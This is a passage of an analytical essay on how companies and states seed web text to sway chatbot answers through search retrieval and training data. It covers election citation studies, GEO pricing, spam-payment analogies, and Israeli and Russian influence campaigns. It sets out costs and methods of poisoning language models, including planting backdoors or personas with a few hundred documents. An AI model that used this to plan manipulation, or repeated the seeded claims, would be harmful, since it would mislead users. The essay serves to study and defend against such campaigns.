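| | Search results | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Several months at least |
| Feedback to the seeder | Ask the chatbot | Wait for a new model, then guess what caused its answers |
| Durability | Until rankings change or the developer blocks the site | As long as the model is in use, if post-training leaves the effect intact |
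| Reversal | Block the site | Corrective training if the developer knows what is wrong, otherwise retraining |
| Reach | Questions for which a chatbot searches and finds the page | Any use of the model, with or without search |

Someone who targets training data has to wait for crawling, curation and training. Training alone took 56 days for the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model.

A seeder can quickly check whether planted pages affect a chatbot's search-based answers, but the answers vary from one attempt to the next. When GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken a Ukrainian village, some answers reported no evidence that it had and others stated it as fact. A seeder therefore has to ask repeatedly, or pay for software that does. *Best AI visibility tools* (2026), a consultant's guide, lists tracking tools from €20 a month. Measuring influence through training data is much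 harder, because the seeder would need a copy of the model trained without the planted pages.

A good position in a chatbot's search results can disappear within days. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, carried a report in August 2026 that ChatGPT Search's citations of Reddit had fallen 86% in four days. A company that had spent a year posting on Reddit to earn those citations would have lost most of what it paid for, probably through no fault of its own.

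Developers can block a site immediately, but the chatbot's answers may not change. GDI tested Claude with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. A similar number of answers agreed with the disputed claim in both conditions (10 and 13), though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Other sites had presumably repeated the same claims.

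### What four assistants cited before an election

The largest test of retrieval so far is *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga. Over ten weeks around Latvia's parliamentary election of October 3, they asked Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews 54 questions in three languages and recorded which sources the 18,263 answers cited. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) gives a breakdown.

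| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The larger figures depend on which outlets the researchers judged to be influenced by a hostile state. They assessed the most-cited source, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia called bb.lv, as following Kremlin narratives.

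Citations of hostile sources did not rise before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages, not from coordinated interference. The lack of a rise is evidence against a last-minute campaign, but a network that publishes at the same rate all year wouldn't cause a rise either.

Differences between the assistants are better evidence for the paper's explanation. In Russian, Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its answers and OpenAI's service in 16.8%, although both received the same questions and could search the same web. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped using two Russian state outlets, Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, which may mean that its search system or filters had changed.

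The pattern was similar in a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, where hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian-language answers and 0.1% of Swedish ones. The rates in Arabic and Somali were below 1%, so the problem isn't common to all minority languages.

The covert Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, despite its millions of articles. Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and other openly Russian institutions supplied far more. A site's standing seems to matter much more in search than the number of pages it publishes, and Russia has spent decades building outlets for Russian speakers abroad. Influence through search no longer looks cheap once the cost of those outlets is included.

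An answer can also cite a hostile source and still be true. Answers to checkable questions were mostly accurate, and some cited Russian sources for facts that Latvian authorities also publish. But only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most-used hostile state media identified them as such.

### Why GDI found a rate of 70%

In its October 2026 test, GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

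An answer counts as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to Russia and questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. Those were about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. Another 60% of Claude's repeating answers flagged or contradicted the claim, compared with 20% of Mistral's.

GDI built its questions from known data voids that Kremlin-aligned sites fill. The 70% is therefore the rate at which the models repeat a claim when hardly anyone else has written about it. Nobody has measured what share of the questions people ask about the war fall into such voids. If it were one in a thousand, and chatbots answered all the others well, they would repeat contested claims in 0.07% of answers.

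A seeder can create a void by inventing an event, such as the capture of a village that never fell. Reliable outlets won't have covered it, but most people won't ask about it, so the seeder has to spread the story, which costs money and may prompt journalists to debunk it. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, the pro-Russian operation, pass through so many outlets that they eventually show up in search results. The Apollo-9 didn't need this publicity because shoppers could find it by asking about wearable devices in general.

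GDI's test also showed that counting citations can miss sources. Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI had to look for sources in the text of the answers. If the same thing happened in the Latvian study, its figures for Claude may be too low.

### Grooming or data voids?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. McKenzie Sadeghi, who wrote the report with Isis Blachez, attributes this to "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of unreliable text so that AI systems will pick it up.

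*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a 2025 article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes that explanation. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok on 13 questions in English, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but used those citations to support a false claim in only four.

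All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions, 14 to questions from the NewsGuard report and 20 to questions the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

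However, a seeder who understands data voids will aim for them, so both explanations predict citations on obscure topics. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) combines the two, suggesting that hostile states may be grooming chatbots by targeting data voids. The Harvard article concedes that somebody may create a void deliberately. It also tested chatbots connected to search engines, so its results can't show whether training on Pravda text had changed the models.

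Separating intent from success resolves part of the disagreement. Dougan's speech in Moscow is direct evidence that at least one propagandist wanted to change AI models. The skeptics have the better case so far on whether the Pravda network has succeeded, since it supplied so few of the citations in Latvia.

But the Latvian results don't fully fit the data-void explanation either. Hostile sources appeared most often in answers on well-documented subjects, including up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. Reliable pages on that subject exist, but perhaps too few are in Russian. Or the search systems may favor pages in the language of the question, whoever wrote them.

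The gap between 5% and 70% is also smaller than it looks. Counting only claims presented as true lowers GDI's figures to 20% and 34%. GDI drew all its questions from data voids, whereas three of the 13 questions in the Harvard article were about widely debunked claims. The two studies also tested different models, about a year and a half apart.

### What companies pay

Marketers call this work generative engine optimization, or GEO. Much of it is writing clear pages that answer customers' questions, though some sellers will also promote products that don't exist.

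In China, sellers offer three-month subscriptions to generative engine optimization (GEO) on ordinary shopping sites for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone. One provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among a chatbot's top three recommendations. *Generative engine optimization cost*, a guide by WebFX, an American agency that sells the service, quotes $1,500 to more than $50,000 a month. These figures all come from sellers and are not evidence that the service works.

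Estimates of the whole market are unreliable. Global Info Research's *Global Generative Engine Optimization (GEO) Services Market 2026* (2026) values it at $1.14 billion in 2025, while Bosson's *Global Generative and Answer Engine Optimization Market Research Report 2026* (2026) puts it at $530 million for the same year. Many marketers still call the work SEO, according to Libert, so this market is hard to separate from the SEO market.

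Adobe's purchase of Semrush, which sells tools for both traditional search and AI answers, is firmer evidence of demand. Adobe (2026) completed the acquisition in April 2026. ContentGrip's *Adobe completes Semrush acquisition to expand brand visibility for CX teams* puts the price at about $1.9 billion, though that also pays for Semrush's established search business. According to Adobe's data, visits from AI services to American retail sites rose 269% in the year to March 2026.

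Whether search is the cheaper target depends on which of these prices a seeder pays. The cheapest Chinese subscription costs about $173 a month. Getting 250 documents into a corpus from the seeder's own site costs about $2,800 at the hypothetical ten cents per article. Suppose those documents are enough to change the Brindle's founding date and the model stays in use for a year.

| | Cost per month of influence |
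|---|---|
| Search, cheapest Chinese subscription | $173 |
| Search, cheapest WebFX agency price | $1,500 |
| Training, if planting always works | $233 |
| Training, if planting works half the time | $467 |

Targeting search results is cheaper than targeting training data at the Chinese price but not at the American one. Even at the American price, search is safer because the kettle company can see within days whether its pages are working and cancel if they aren't. If it targets training data, it spends the $2,800 long before anyone can test the new model. A seeder who wants a backdoor or a different persona has to target training data, because a page in the search results doesn't change the model itself.

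### When would competitors hold back?

If the Brindle's maker manipulates a chatbot's recommendations, its rival has a reason to do the same. The founder of one Chinese GEO firm told the state broadcaster that "every business loves it", and that his clients all hope their competitors won't do it. Hu (2025) models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both lose if both cheat.

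Suppose chatbot users bring two kettle companies $10,000 of profit a month, split equally. Manipulation costs a company $500 a month and works half the time. If only one company's attempt works, that company takes the whole market. If both work, the chatbot's advice becomes so bad that the market shrinks to 40% of its size. The table shows the average monthly profit of the Brindle's maker.

| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
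|---|---|---|
| Brindle's maker holds back | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Brindle's maker manipulates | $7,000 | $3,750 |

In any single month, manipulating pays better whatever the rival does. Now suppose that each company holds back until the other manipulates, and then manipulates forever. Cheating gains the Brindle's maker $2,000 in the first month and costs it $1,250 in every later one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on δ, the value today of a dollar of profit next month. Both companies hold back if

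δ ≥ (*s* − 2*c*) / (*s* + (1 − β)*s*²),

where *s* is the chance that manipulation works, *c* is its cost as a share of the market's monthly profit, and β is the share of the market left when both succeed. Here *s* is 0.5, *c* is 0.05 and β is 0.4, so δ must be at least 0.62. Higher costs and greater damage from joint manipulation both make restraint easier.

An established company values a dollar next month almost as much as a dollar today, so by this rule restraint should be common. The Chinese market suggests that it isn't. The mismatch is probably because Hu assumes that each company immediately sees what the other has done, which Hu calls the best case for restraint. In practice, a company sees only that a chatbot has stopped recommending its kettle, which could have an innocent cause.

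The threshold for δ also depends on whether the cost recurs and how long the rival retaliates. If the $500 buys software that the company can use forever, δ must be at least 0.73, because later manipulation is free. If the rival retaliates for only one month, the threshold in the original example rises to 0.80.

Hu finds that a partial defense can encourage manipulation. Suppose manipulation costs $500 for a 50% chance of success and $1,000 for certain success. If both companies are certain to succeed, they ruin the market for each other, so they hold back if δ is at least 0.50. If the developer cuts the success rate to 50%, that threshold rises to 0.62. A company with a δ of 0.55 would then start manipulating after the defense improved, because the damage from joint success falls faster than the gain from cheating.

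A defense can also have no effect. With these costs, a company whose δ is 0.5 does best by aiming for a 50% success rate, so lowering the highest achievable rate from 100% to 60% doesn't affect it. Raising the price of guaranteed success from $1,000 to $2,500 would make holding back the better choice. A δ this low describes a seller that may be gone in a month or two, which is true of some spammers but not of most kettle companies.

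Hu also considers many competitors and finds that restraint becomes easier once many are manipulating, because they have to share the gains. That result is doubtful. When applied to two companies, the many-player formula double-counts the gain from being the only one to succeed, which the two-player model counts once. It also doesn't account for the position of a company deciding whether to join in. If five of ten companies manipulate and each succeeds half the time, a company that holds back keeps about 0.3% of the market on average, while one that joins them gets about 17% before costs.

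The model applies poorly to governments. Two kettle companies can reward each other for restraint, but a state spreading a false story about a village has no competitor whose restraint would benefit it.

### When one page serves both targets

A page written for search can enter a training corpus at no extra cost. Common Crawl, which saved tens of thousands of Pravda articles, may save the page too. A page that ranks well is also more likely to attract useful links.

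Articles published to influence search can also end up in training data, but the benefit depends on volume. At a 0.9% chance of inclusion per article, the dozen or so about the Apollo-9 would add an average of about 0.1 documents to a corpus, so a small advertiser gains almost nothing. A campaign that publishes 28,000 articles for search would add about 250 at no extra cost. But a few pages on well-regarded sites work best for search, while planting a claim in training data takes many differently worded pages, so a campaign designed for one will usually be inefficient for the other.

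Training can also affect search, because the model often chooses what to search for and how much weight to give each result. A model that learned in training that the Brindle dates from 2019 is presumably more likely to discount a retrieved page that gives 1911, while for a model that learned 1911, a single retrieved page may be enough to confirm the error.

When planted pages succeed in search, everyone can see them, including the developer, who can remove a suspicious site from both the search results and the next training corpus. A seeder who mainly wants to influence training may therefore do better if its pages never appear in a chatbot's citations. Exposure can also fill the data void that allowed the planted pages to succeed. Chinese media covered the Apollo-9 widely after the broadcast, so a model trained on that coverage will probably learn that the wristband was a hoax.

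## Can payment controls that hurt spammers also stop political seeders?

Developers can filter planted text or block the sites that carry it. Another approach is to cut off the money that pays for it. This worked well for a while against some kinds of email spam.

### One sale for every 12.5 million emails

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how much money spam brought in. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails so that they led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copy of an online pharmacy recorded attempted purchases without taking any money.

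Almost 350 million pharmacy emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or about $7.80 per million emails. A spammer typically split the revenue with the business that ran the pharmacy, which would leave the spammer about $3.90 per million. Hiring someone to send a million emails cost a little under $80, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about $76 on each million.

Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues inferred that its operators were probably advertising their own pharmacy business and sending the spam at a much lower cost. They thought the margins might still be thin enough for new defenses to make such campaigns unprofitable, but warned against applying their sales rate to other spam.

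### Closing the spammers' bank accounts

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion spam-advertised web addresses over three months and placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks received the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software.

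Spammers could replace a domain for under $1 and rent hosting for as little as $30 a month. But a new merchant account, which a shop needs in order to take card payments, took days or weeks to set up. Few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers, so the spam business depended on the few that did.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 of these businesses for two years as brand owners began trying to shut down their accounts. A brand owner would order from a shop, use the card record to identify its bank, and complain to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. The shop usually stopped using the account within a month. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, so losing an account could cost the shop over $1 million.

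The researchers kept placing orders after each account went out of use.

| What happened to later orders | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Next payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Next payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later payment succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced shops to change banks, which was expensive but rarely put them out of business. The exception was counterfeit software, where payments stopped for good after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. One software company had pursued every seller and every new account those sellers opened. Those numbers are small, but a participant in a Russian-language forum also reported that all the programs selling counterfeit software had closed.

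Complaints against pharmacies were less systematic, and the pharmacies adapted. Some asked customers for identity documents to keep investigators out, which also drove away real customers. One marketer said only about 10% of orders were going through. Other sellers dropped the complaining company's products or hid from the banks what they were selling. By 2016, payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators, according to a talk by McCoy (2016).

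Even so, a test purchase cost the defenders tens of dollars, while a closed account could cost the seller thousands of times as much.

### Spam had to pay for itself

Closing accounts worked because spammers relied on sales to pay for their next campaign. Suppose a campaign spends *B* dollars this month, earns back *r* dollars for each dollar spent, and receives *F* dollars from an outside funder. Its budget next month is

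*rB* + *F*.

A spammer has no outside funder, so *F* is zero. If *r* is 1.1, a monthly budget of $1,000 grows to about $3,100 after a year. If closed accounts cut *r* to 0.8, the budget shrinks to $69 over the same period, and a profit-seeking spammer gives up well before then.

A contractor paid by a government might receive $1,000 a month and sell nothing. The contractor's *r* is already zero, so payment controls can't lower it. A wealthy donor can fund a campaign the same way, and volunteers such as the Pro-Animal Wikipedians need hardly any money.

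Political seeding also leaves investigators without a purchase to trace. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers behind the spam studies, told Krebs on Security, a cybersecurity news site, that anyone who can buy a product can follow the record to the seller's account. A website that defends a war sells nothing to its visitors. The funder pays a contractor, perhaps within one country, and no outsider can trigger a payment to see where the money goes.

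Such campaigns can last for years. *Secondary Infektion at a Glance* describes a Russian operation that ran from 2014 to 2020 and posted at least 2,500 items on more than 300 platforms. Its operators abandoned most accounts after one post, so those accounts could not build a following. A business that depended on sales could hardly have advertised that way for six years.

### Commercial seeders still need customers

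Payment controls can still stop a company that promotes a counterfeit or nonexistent product. If a real seller had been taking orders for the Apollo-9 wristband, a test purchase would have identified the seller's bank, and the card networks would have had grounds to act.

Payment controls are much less useful against the maker of the Brindle, because it sells real kettles and almost any bank would want its business. A false founding date might break advertising law, but it doesn't make the kettle counterfeit. A developer can instead reduce what the company earns from seeding by removing its planted pages from search results or correcting the model's preference for the Brindle.

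Agencies that sell influence over chatbots are easier to reach because they have to advertise to strangers. In China, they sell subscriptions on ordinary shopping sites, starting at about $520. A developer could buy one for an invented product, see which websites publish the articles, and block those websites, which would also block articles the agency placed there for other clients. Researchers have found networks of link sellers this way. The shopping site could also close the agency's store. Agencies would probably start vetting their customers, as the pharmacies did, but they would lose the revenue from every real customer they turned away.

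### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Clock Tower X is an American firm led by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for most of the race. Israel hired it in 2025 through Havas, an international media company. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reported that the $6 million contract included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations." Most of the work targeted people rather than AI models, especially young Americans on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

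*Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that Havas would pay Clock Tower X $1.5 million a month for four months. Each month, Clock Tower X would produce at least 100 videos, graphics and other items, make 5,000 variants of them, and deliver 50 million paid views at under $2 per thousand.

A December 2025 filing raised the total to $9 million, Poulson reported in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. By May 2026 the firm had received over $15 million. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) used another filing to show where much of that money went.

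| Recipient | Amount | Work or business |
|---|---|---|
| SparkFire | $6 million | Text messages written by AI |
| Portman Road Strategies | Just under $5 million | Media placement, consulting, polling and advertising |
| Salem Media Representatives | Over $500,000 | Advertisements |
| Three Tech | Almost $500,000 | Software development |
| Clock Tower X and others | About $3 million | Everything else |

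A June 2026 filing by Clock Tower X (2026) then listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million for April to October, all labeled "Digital Advertising." These payments total $31.5 million, which together with the first $15 million makes $46.5 million. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, which summarizes an investigation by the news site Drop Site, gives the same figure, so its figure appears to combine several agreements.

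Nobody outside the campaign can say how much of the $46.5 million paid for text meant for AI models. The cost of the websites might be part of the last row of the table, or of Portman Road's $5 million. At most about $8.5 million of the first $15 million could have gone to the websites, because the rest was spent on text messages and Salem's advertisements.

The output was small compared with the Pravda network's. Drop Site counted hundreds of blog posts, and most of the sites had a few hundred visitors a month. If there were 500 posts and each had the 0.9% chance of inclusion estimated earlier for an article on a seeder's own site, about five would reach a given corpus. If all 500 cost a million dollars, that would be $2,000 per post, compared with the hypothetical ten cents used for the Brindle.

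### The Social Design Agency's 200,000 pages

Russia's Social Design Agency seems to have chosen to publish in volume. According to the leaked plan that Baker and Bengani describe, dated January 15, 2026, the agency's German project had already created 200,000 web pages. That is the agency's own count, and the plan doesn't name the websites. The journalists did confirm that 42 websites shown in screenshots of the agency's publishing system exist.

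At ten cents a page, 200,000 pages would cost $20,000. At the same 0.9% rate, about 1,800 of them would enter a corpus that includes German text, far more than the 250 that created the gibberish backdoor. The actual number would probably be lower, because an English-only corpus like Olmo 3's would exclude the German pages, and deduplication would remove many of them if they were lightly edited copies of Wikipedia.

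The agency also worked on fake think tanks. One site rewrote a French institute's paper to conclude that Europe faced a political and economic crisis, which the original did not say. Near-duplicate filters may miss a thorough rewrite like this.

### Which chokepoints remain?

Defenders still have several chokepoints against funded campaigns, but none works as well as closing a spammer's bank account does against spam.

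Sanctions bar Western companies from working for the Social Design Agency and make it riskier for intermediaries to help. The United States sanctioned its founder in 2024, but the leaked files, which run to April 2026, include new projects. A Russian agency can pay Russian writers in rubles and host its sites at home. Almost all of the 42 websites shared one Russian IP address. Western hosting companies could not take them down, but the shared address made the sites easy to link together and block.

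Hosting companies can act faster than governments, but a provider suspended the three Armenian reference sites only on June 9, two days after Armenia voted. The sites had been registered in January, so Common Crawl's monthly crawls could have saved their pages several times by then, and suspending a site doesn't remove those copies. The provider did not explain its decision. A new domain costs only about $10.

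American law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register as its agents and file copies of their material. The work remains legal, but the filings give developers evidence they would otherwise have to find themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* identified 11 websites of the firm Clock Tower X, all of which carry a notice naming Israel. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 38 filings of the firm's material between May 29 and August 2, 2026.

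Some filings reproduce whole articles, such as a February one from Clock Tower X promoting an American-owned nuclear facility in Israel. A developer could block the 11 domains in minutes, then search its corpus for copies of the filed text from other sites. Whether it should exclude openly sponsored advocacy is a separate question. The Social Design Agency hides its role, so registration doesn't help developers find its text.

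Contractors worry about their reputations, so publicity may make some of them quit. Shaw reports that SKDK, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, ended a $600,000 contract with Israel amid a backlash over plans for automated social media posts, which SKDK denied carrying out. But losing SKDK barely slowed Israel down. Clock Tower X drafted its contract on August 27, 2025, two days before SKDK ended its registration and almost three weeks before the news site Sludge published its investigation of SKDK. By early October, three new firms had contracts worth at least $10 million.

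Suppliers further down the chain may not know who their client is. The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, told Responsible Statecraft that it had sold advertising without realizing the buyer was working for Israel. feralamerica's *Entirely Unaware* describes a data company that said it learned from the reporter's email that one of its resellers had registered as a foreign agent. Better checks on customers would let such companies refuse the work. The checks would mainly hamper advertising and text messaging, because a seeder who only wants to publish articles needs little more than a writer, a domain and a host.

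### Can the funder tell whether it worked?

A company that pays for seeding can judge the results by its sales, but a government has no comparable figure. It can count pages and views, which contractors can supply without changing any chatbot's answers. Clock Tower X's 50 million monthly views would cost less than $100,000 at the agreed price, a small part of its $1.5 million monthly fee. The contract's performance measures also include "sentiment movement" among the people the firm reaches, but many other things affect what Americans think of Israel.

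Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from its websites, but declined to release data (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*). The team had tested the pages on a simulated AI platform, which may not behave like a commercial chatbot. When Axios tried ChatGPT with wording from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner also failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network.

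Experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis of chatbot answers and training data nevertheless judged that the campaign was working. Both findings could be right, since a model can learn from a page without citing it, and a few reporters' questions could easily miss a narrow effect. But finding the campaign's pages in training data wouldn't show that they had changed any answers.

The Social Design Agency reported its successes in views. It claimed 86 million for a false story that President Zelensky had bought apartments in Dubai, including 10 million from 19 of the project's own contractors. It claimed another 10.6 million for a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a French villa. His denial was described in a leaked chat as a sign of success, and he then won the election decisively.

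A funder who can't measure influence may refuse to pay for it, or may keep paying for something that doesn't work. Israel tripled its monthly payments to Clock Tower X from $1.5 million to $4.5 million, while the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of Israel rose from 53% to 60% in a year. This doesn't prove the campaign failed, because opinion might have fallen further without it. Much of the money also paid for text messages and advertisements instead of web pages meant for chatbots.

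Developers could make these contracts harder to sell by testing known campaigns and publishing the results, including when they find no effect. The tests would have to cover enough questions to be convincing, and competent seeders would also learn from the results which methods work. If people warn without evidence that a campaign is succeeding, the contractor can show those warnings to its client when the contract comes up for renewal.

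## When is seeding the same thing as public relations?

Clock Tower X is a registered agent with a public contract, and much of its work is publishing text that favors a client, as public relations firms have always done. A developer who wants to block manipulation but not ordinary persuasion needs a way to tell them apart.

There are five obvious tests for telling seeding from public relations: whether the text is false, whether it hides its author, whether coordinated text is presented as independent agreement, whether the publisher wrote it for machines, and whether they meant to influence models. We can see how well the tests work by applying them to four cases. The maker of the Brindle kettle publishes accurate product pages. Clock Tower X runs websites that name Israel as their funder. The Hanover Institute publishes anonymous reports on Israel. Some people publish hopeful stories about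 AI to improve future models.

### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that looks like an American think tank. Between August 6 and 14, 2026, it published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words, according to a Guardian count cited in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). Seventy-three of them appeared on August 12 and 13, and none has a named author. The Guardian found no physical address or legal entity behind the name. The site's terms of use refer to the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established" without naming the state.

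The sponsor is easier to find, because a notice at the foot of each page names Piro, a New York media company that works for Israel's government advertising agency through the German arm of Havas. Piro has registered as a foreign agent, and the institute says it files every report with the U.S. Justice Department. By September 4, the department had numbered these filings only up to 60, so either some filings contain several reports or some reports are missing.

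Almost every headline on the institute's site is a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that the site has an llms.txt file, which makes a site easier for language models to read. The institute is also linked to Res, a Seattle company that helps clients appear in AI answers. Res's website hosted a copy of the institute's homepage until Politico asked about it, according to Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*. Language models probably wrote the institute's reports too. The detector GPTZero flagged all 12 of the randomly chosen reports tested for Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* as machine-written, 11 of them with high confidence.

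News reports disagree about the price. Responsible Statecraft put it at $900,000 and Politico at $100,000, because Piro filed two work orders.

| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 30, 2026 | July 20, 2026 |
| Name | Digital Storytelling Pilot | Fact-Based Content Initiative |
| Amount | $900,000, including $400,000 for video production | $100,000, in two monthly installments |
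| Work | Scripts, videos, distribution and measurement | Research, editorial work, production and distribution planning |

The first order, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), mentions neither AI nor the institute. The second order fits the reports much better, so $100,000 is the better estimate. 404 Media dates the second order to June 20, but The Jerusalem Post gives July 20, and Piro reported it to the department on July 29. The Jerusalem Post also notes that the filings don't show whether Israel paid the full $1 million, or whether either order was only for the institute.

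Politico soon got ChatGPT and Perplexity to cite the reports by asking neutral questions. When The Jerusalem Post asked whether the Israeli military is the most moral army, Perplexity relied heavily on the institute, while Claude and Gemini didn't cite it and Grok cited nothing. These few answers show that search systems found the site, but they don't show that any model had trained on it.

### Five tests, four cases

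| | Brindle product pages | Clock Tower X | Hanover Institute | Hopeful AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False? | No | Disputed | Mostly not, but slanted | Fiction |
| Author hidden? | No | No | Writers yes, sponsor no | Sometimes |
| Poses as independent agreement? | No | Partly | Partly | Possibly |
| Written for machines? | Partly | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| Meant to influence models? | Partly | Yes | Probably | Yes |

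**Falsehood.** Much of what the Hanover Institute publishes is accurate. Its *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) debunks an antisemitic conspiracy theory and reports that ChatGPT refuted it in all 20 wordings tried. Another report, *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026), compares records from 20 American universities and finds only a weak link between foreign funding and antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister has blamed foreign money for them.

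The slant comes from the choice of facts and questions. The Hanover Institute's *Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?* (2026) cites Israel's own count that at least 936 of the 2,125 Palestinians killed in 2014 were militants. It attributes the figure properly, but the title's question is so extreme that almost any evidence of armed resistance makes the answer "no." According to Wullman, 20 reports respond to accusations such as genocide or apartheid by pointing out that no court has issued a final verdict. This is true but doesn't address the evidence behind the accusations.

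Suppose testers compare a kettle called the Brindle with its rival 20 times, and the Brindle wins eight times. The maker can publish an accurate page about each win, and a model trained only on those pages would predict that the Brindle always wins.

The clearest falsehoods concern the institute itself. It originally claimed to have no external funding, according to *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (2026), an article in +972 Magazine. It also describes the research it cites as peer-reviewed and academic, though Responsible Statecraft found that it often cites the Israeli military and foreign ministry. But a strict test for falsehood would also reject all hopeful fiction about AI, because the events in it never happened.

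**Hidden authorship.** Whether the institute hides its authorship depends on whether "author" means the writer or the sponsor. It doesn't name its writers, but Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* notes that the About page doesn't hide the connection to Israel. The institute says it leaves out names because findings should be judged by their sources and because the subject attracts harassment. Both reasons are respectable, although the reports don't link to their sources, which makes them slower to check.

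Product pages rarely name their writers, and banning anonymous text would remove most of what people write on forums. The sponsor's name matters more than the writer's, because the sponsor decides which facts to leave out. But some sponsors disclose their role only partly. Lawfare describes websites linked to the Pentagon whose notices no longer mention the military command behind an earlier version, and whose social media profiles carry no notice.

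Seeded text can make one source seem like several independent ones. Suppose each independent source that supports a claim doubles the odds that it is true. Ten such sources turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. If one sponsor paid for all ten, they should count as one source, and the odds should be only 2 to 1. Clock Tower X's sites all name Israel, but a chatbot that retrieves three of them may still count them as three sources. The institute has only one site, but 88 of its reports cite the same 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments a total of 454 times, which can make one study look like a large body of research.

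People who sincerely agree also coordinate, as the writers of hopeful AI stories might, and newspapers reprint the same agency report without deceiving anyone. This is still the most useful of the five tests for a developer, because the number of independent sources behind a claim matters regardless of the publisher's motives, and a developer can estimate that number by comparing pages across the corpus.

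Testing whether text was written for machines flags people it shouldn't. Stories meant to improve future models fail this test completely, even if their authors are open about their purpose. An ordinary company fails it partly, because it too wants chatbots to understand its product pages. Question headlines and short summaries help human readers as well as machines. A narrower test would be whether a site shows crawlers text that it hides from people, but none of the four cases depends on doing that.

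Clock Tower X's contract states that the work is meant to influence chatbots. Parscale confirmed this to the Washington Examiner and defended the work on the grounds that the firm's filings disclose it. Piro's filings state no such aim. Its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the firm's job was to publish accurate facts and counter misinformation, but he had also advertised Piro's ability to influence chatbots on LinkedIn. A test based on stated intent would therefore treat the franker firm more harshly, and a filter can't detect intent anyway.

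### Offering the text openly

A better question than any of the five tests is whether the developer would accept the text if the publisher offered it openly and disclosed its origin. The definition of poisoning suggests this question, because that definition depends on what the developer would reject.

A developer might well accept the institute's reports as Israeli government advocacy, since a model should be able to describe what governments argue, but would have good reason to reject them if they were presented as independent research. The Brindle's product pages are useful as statements by the manufacturer.

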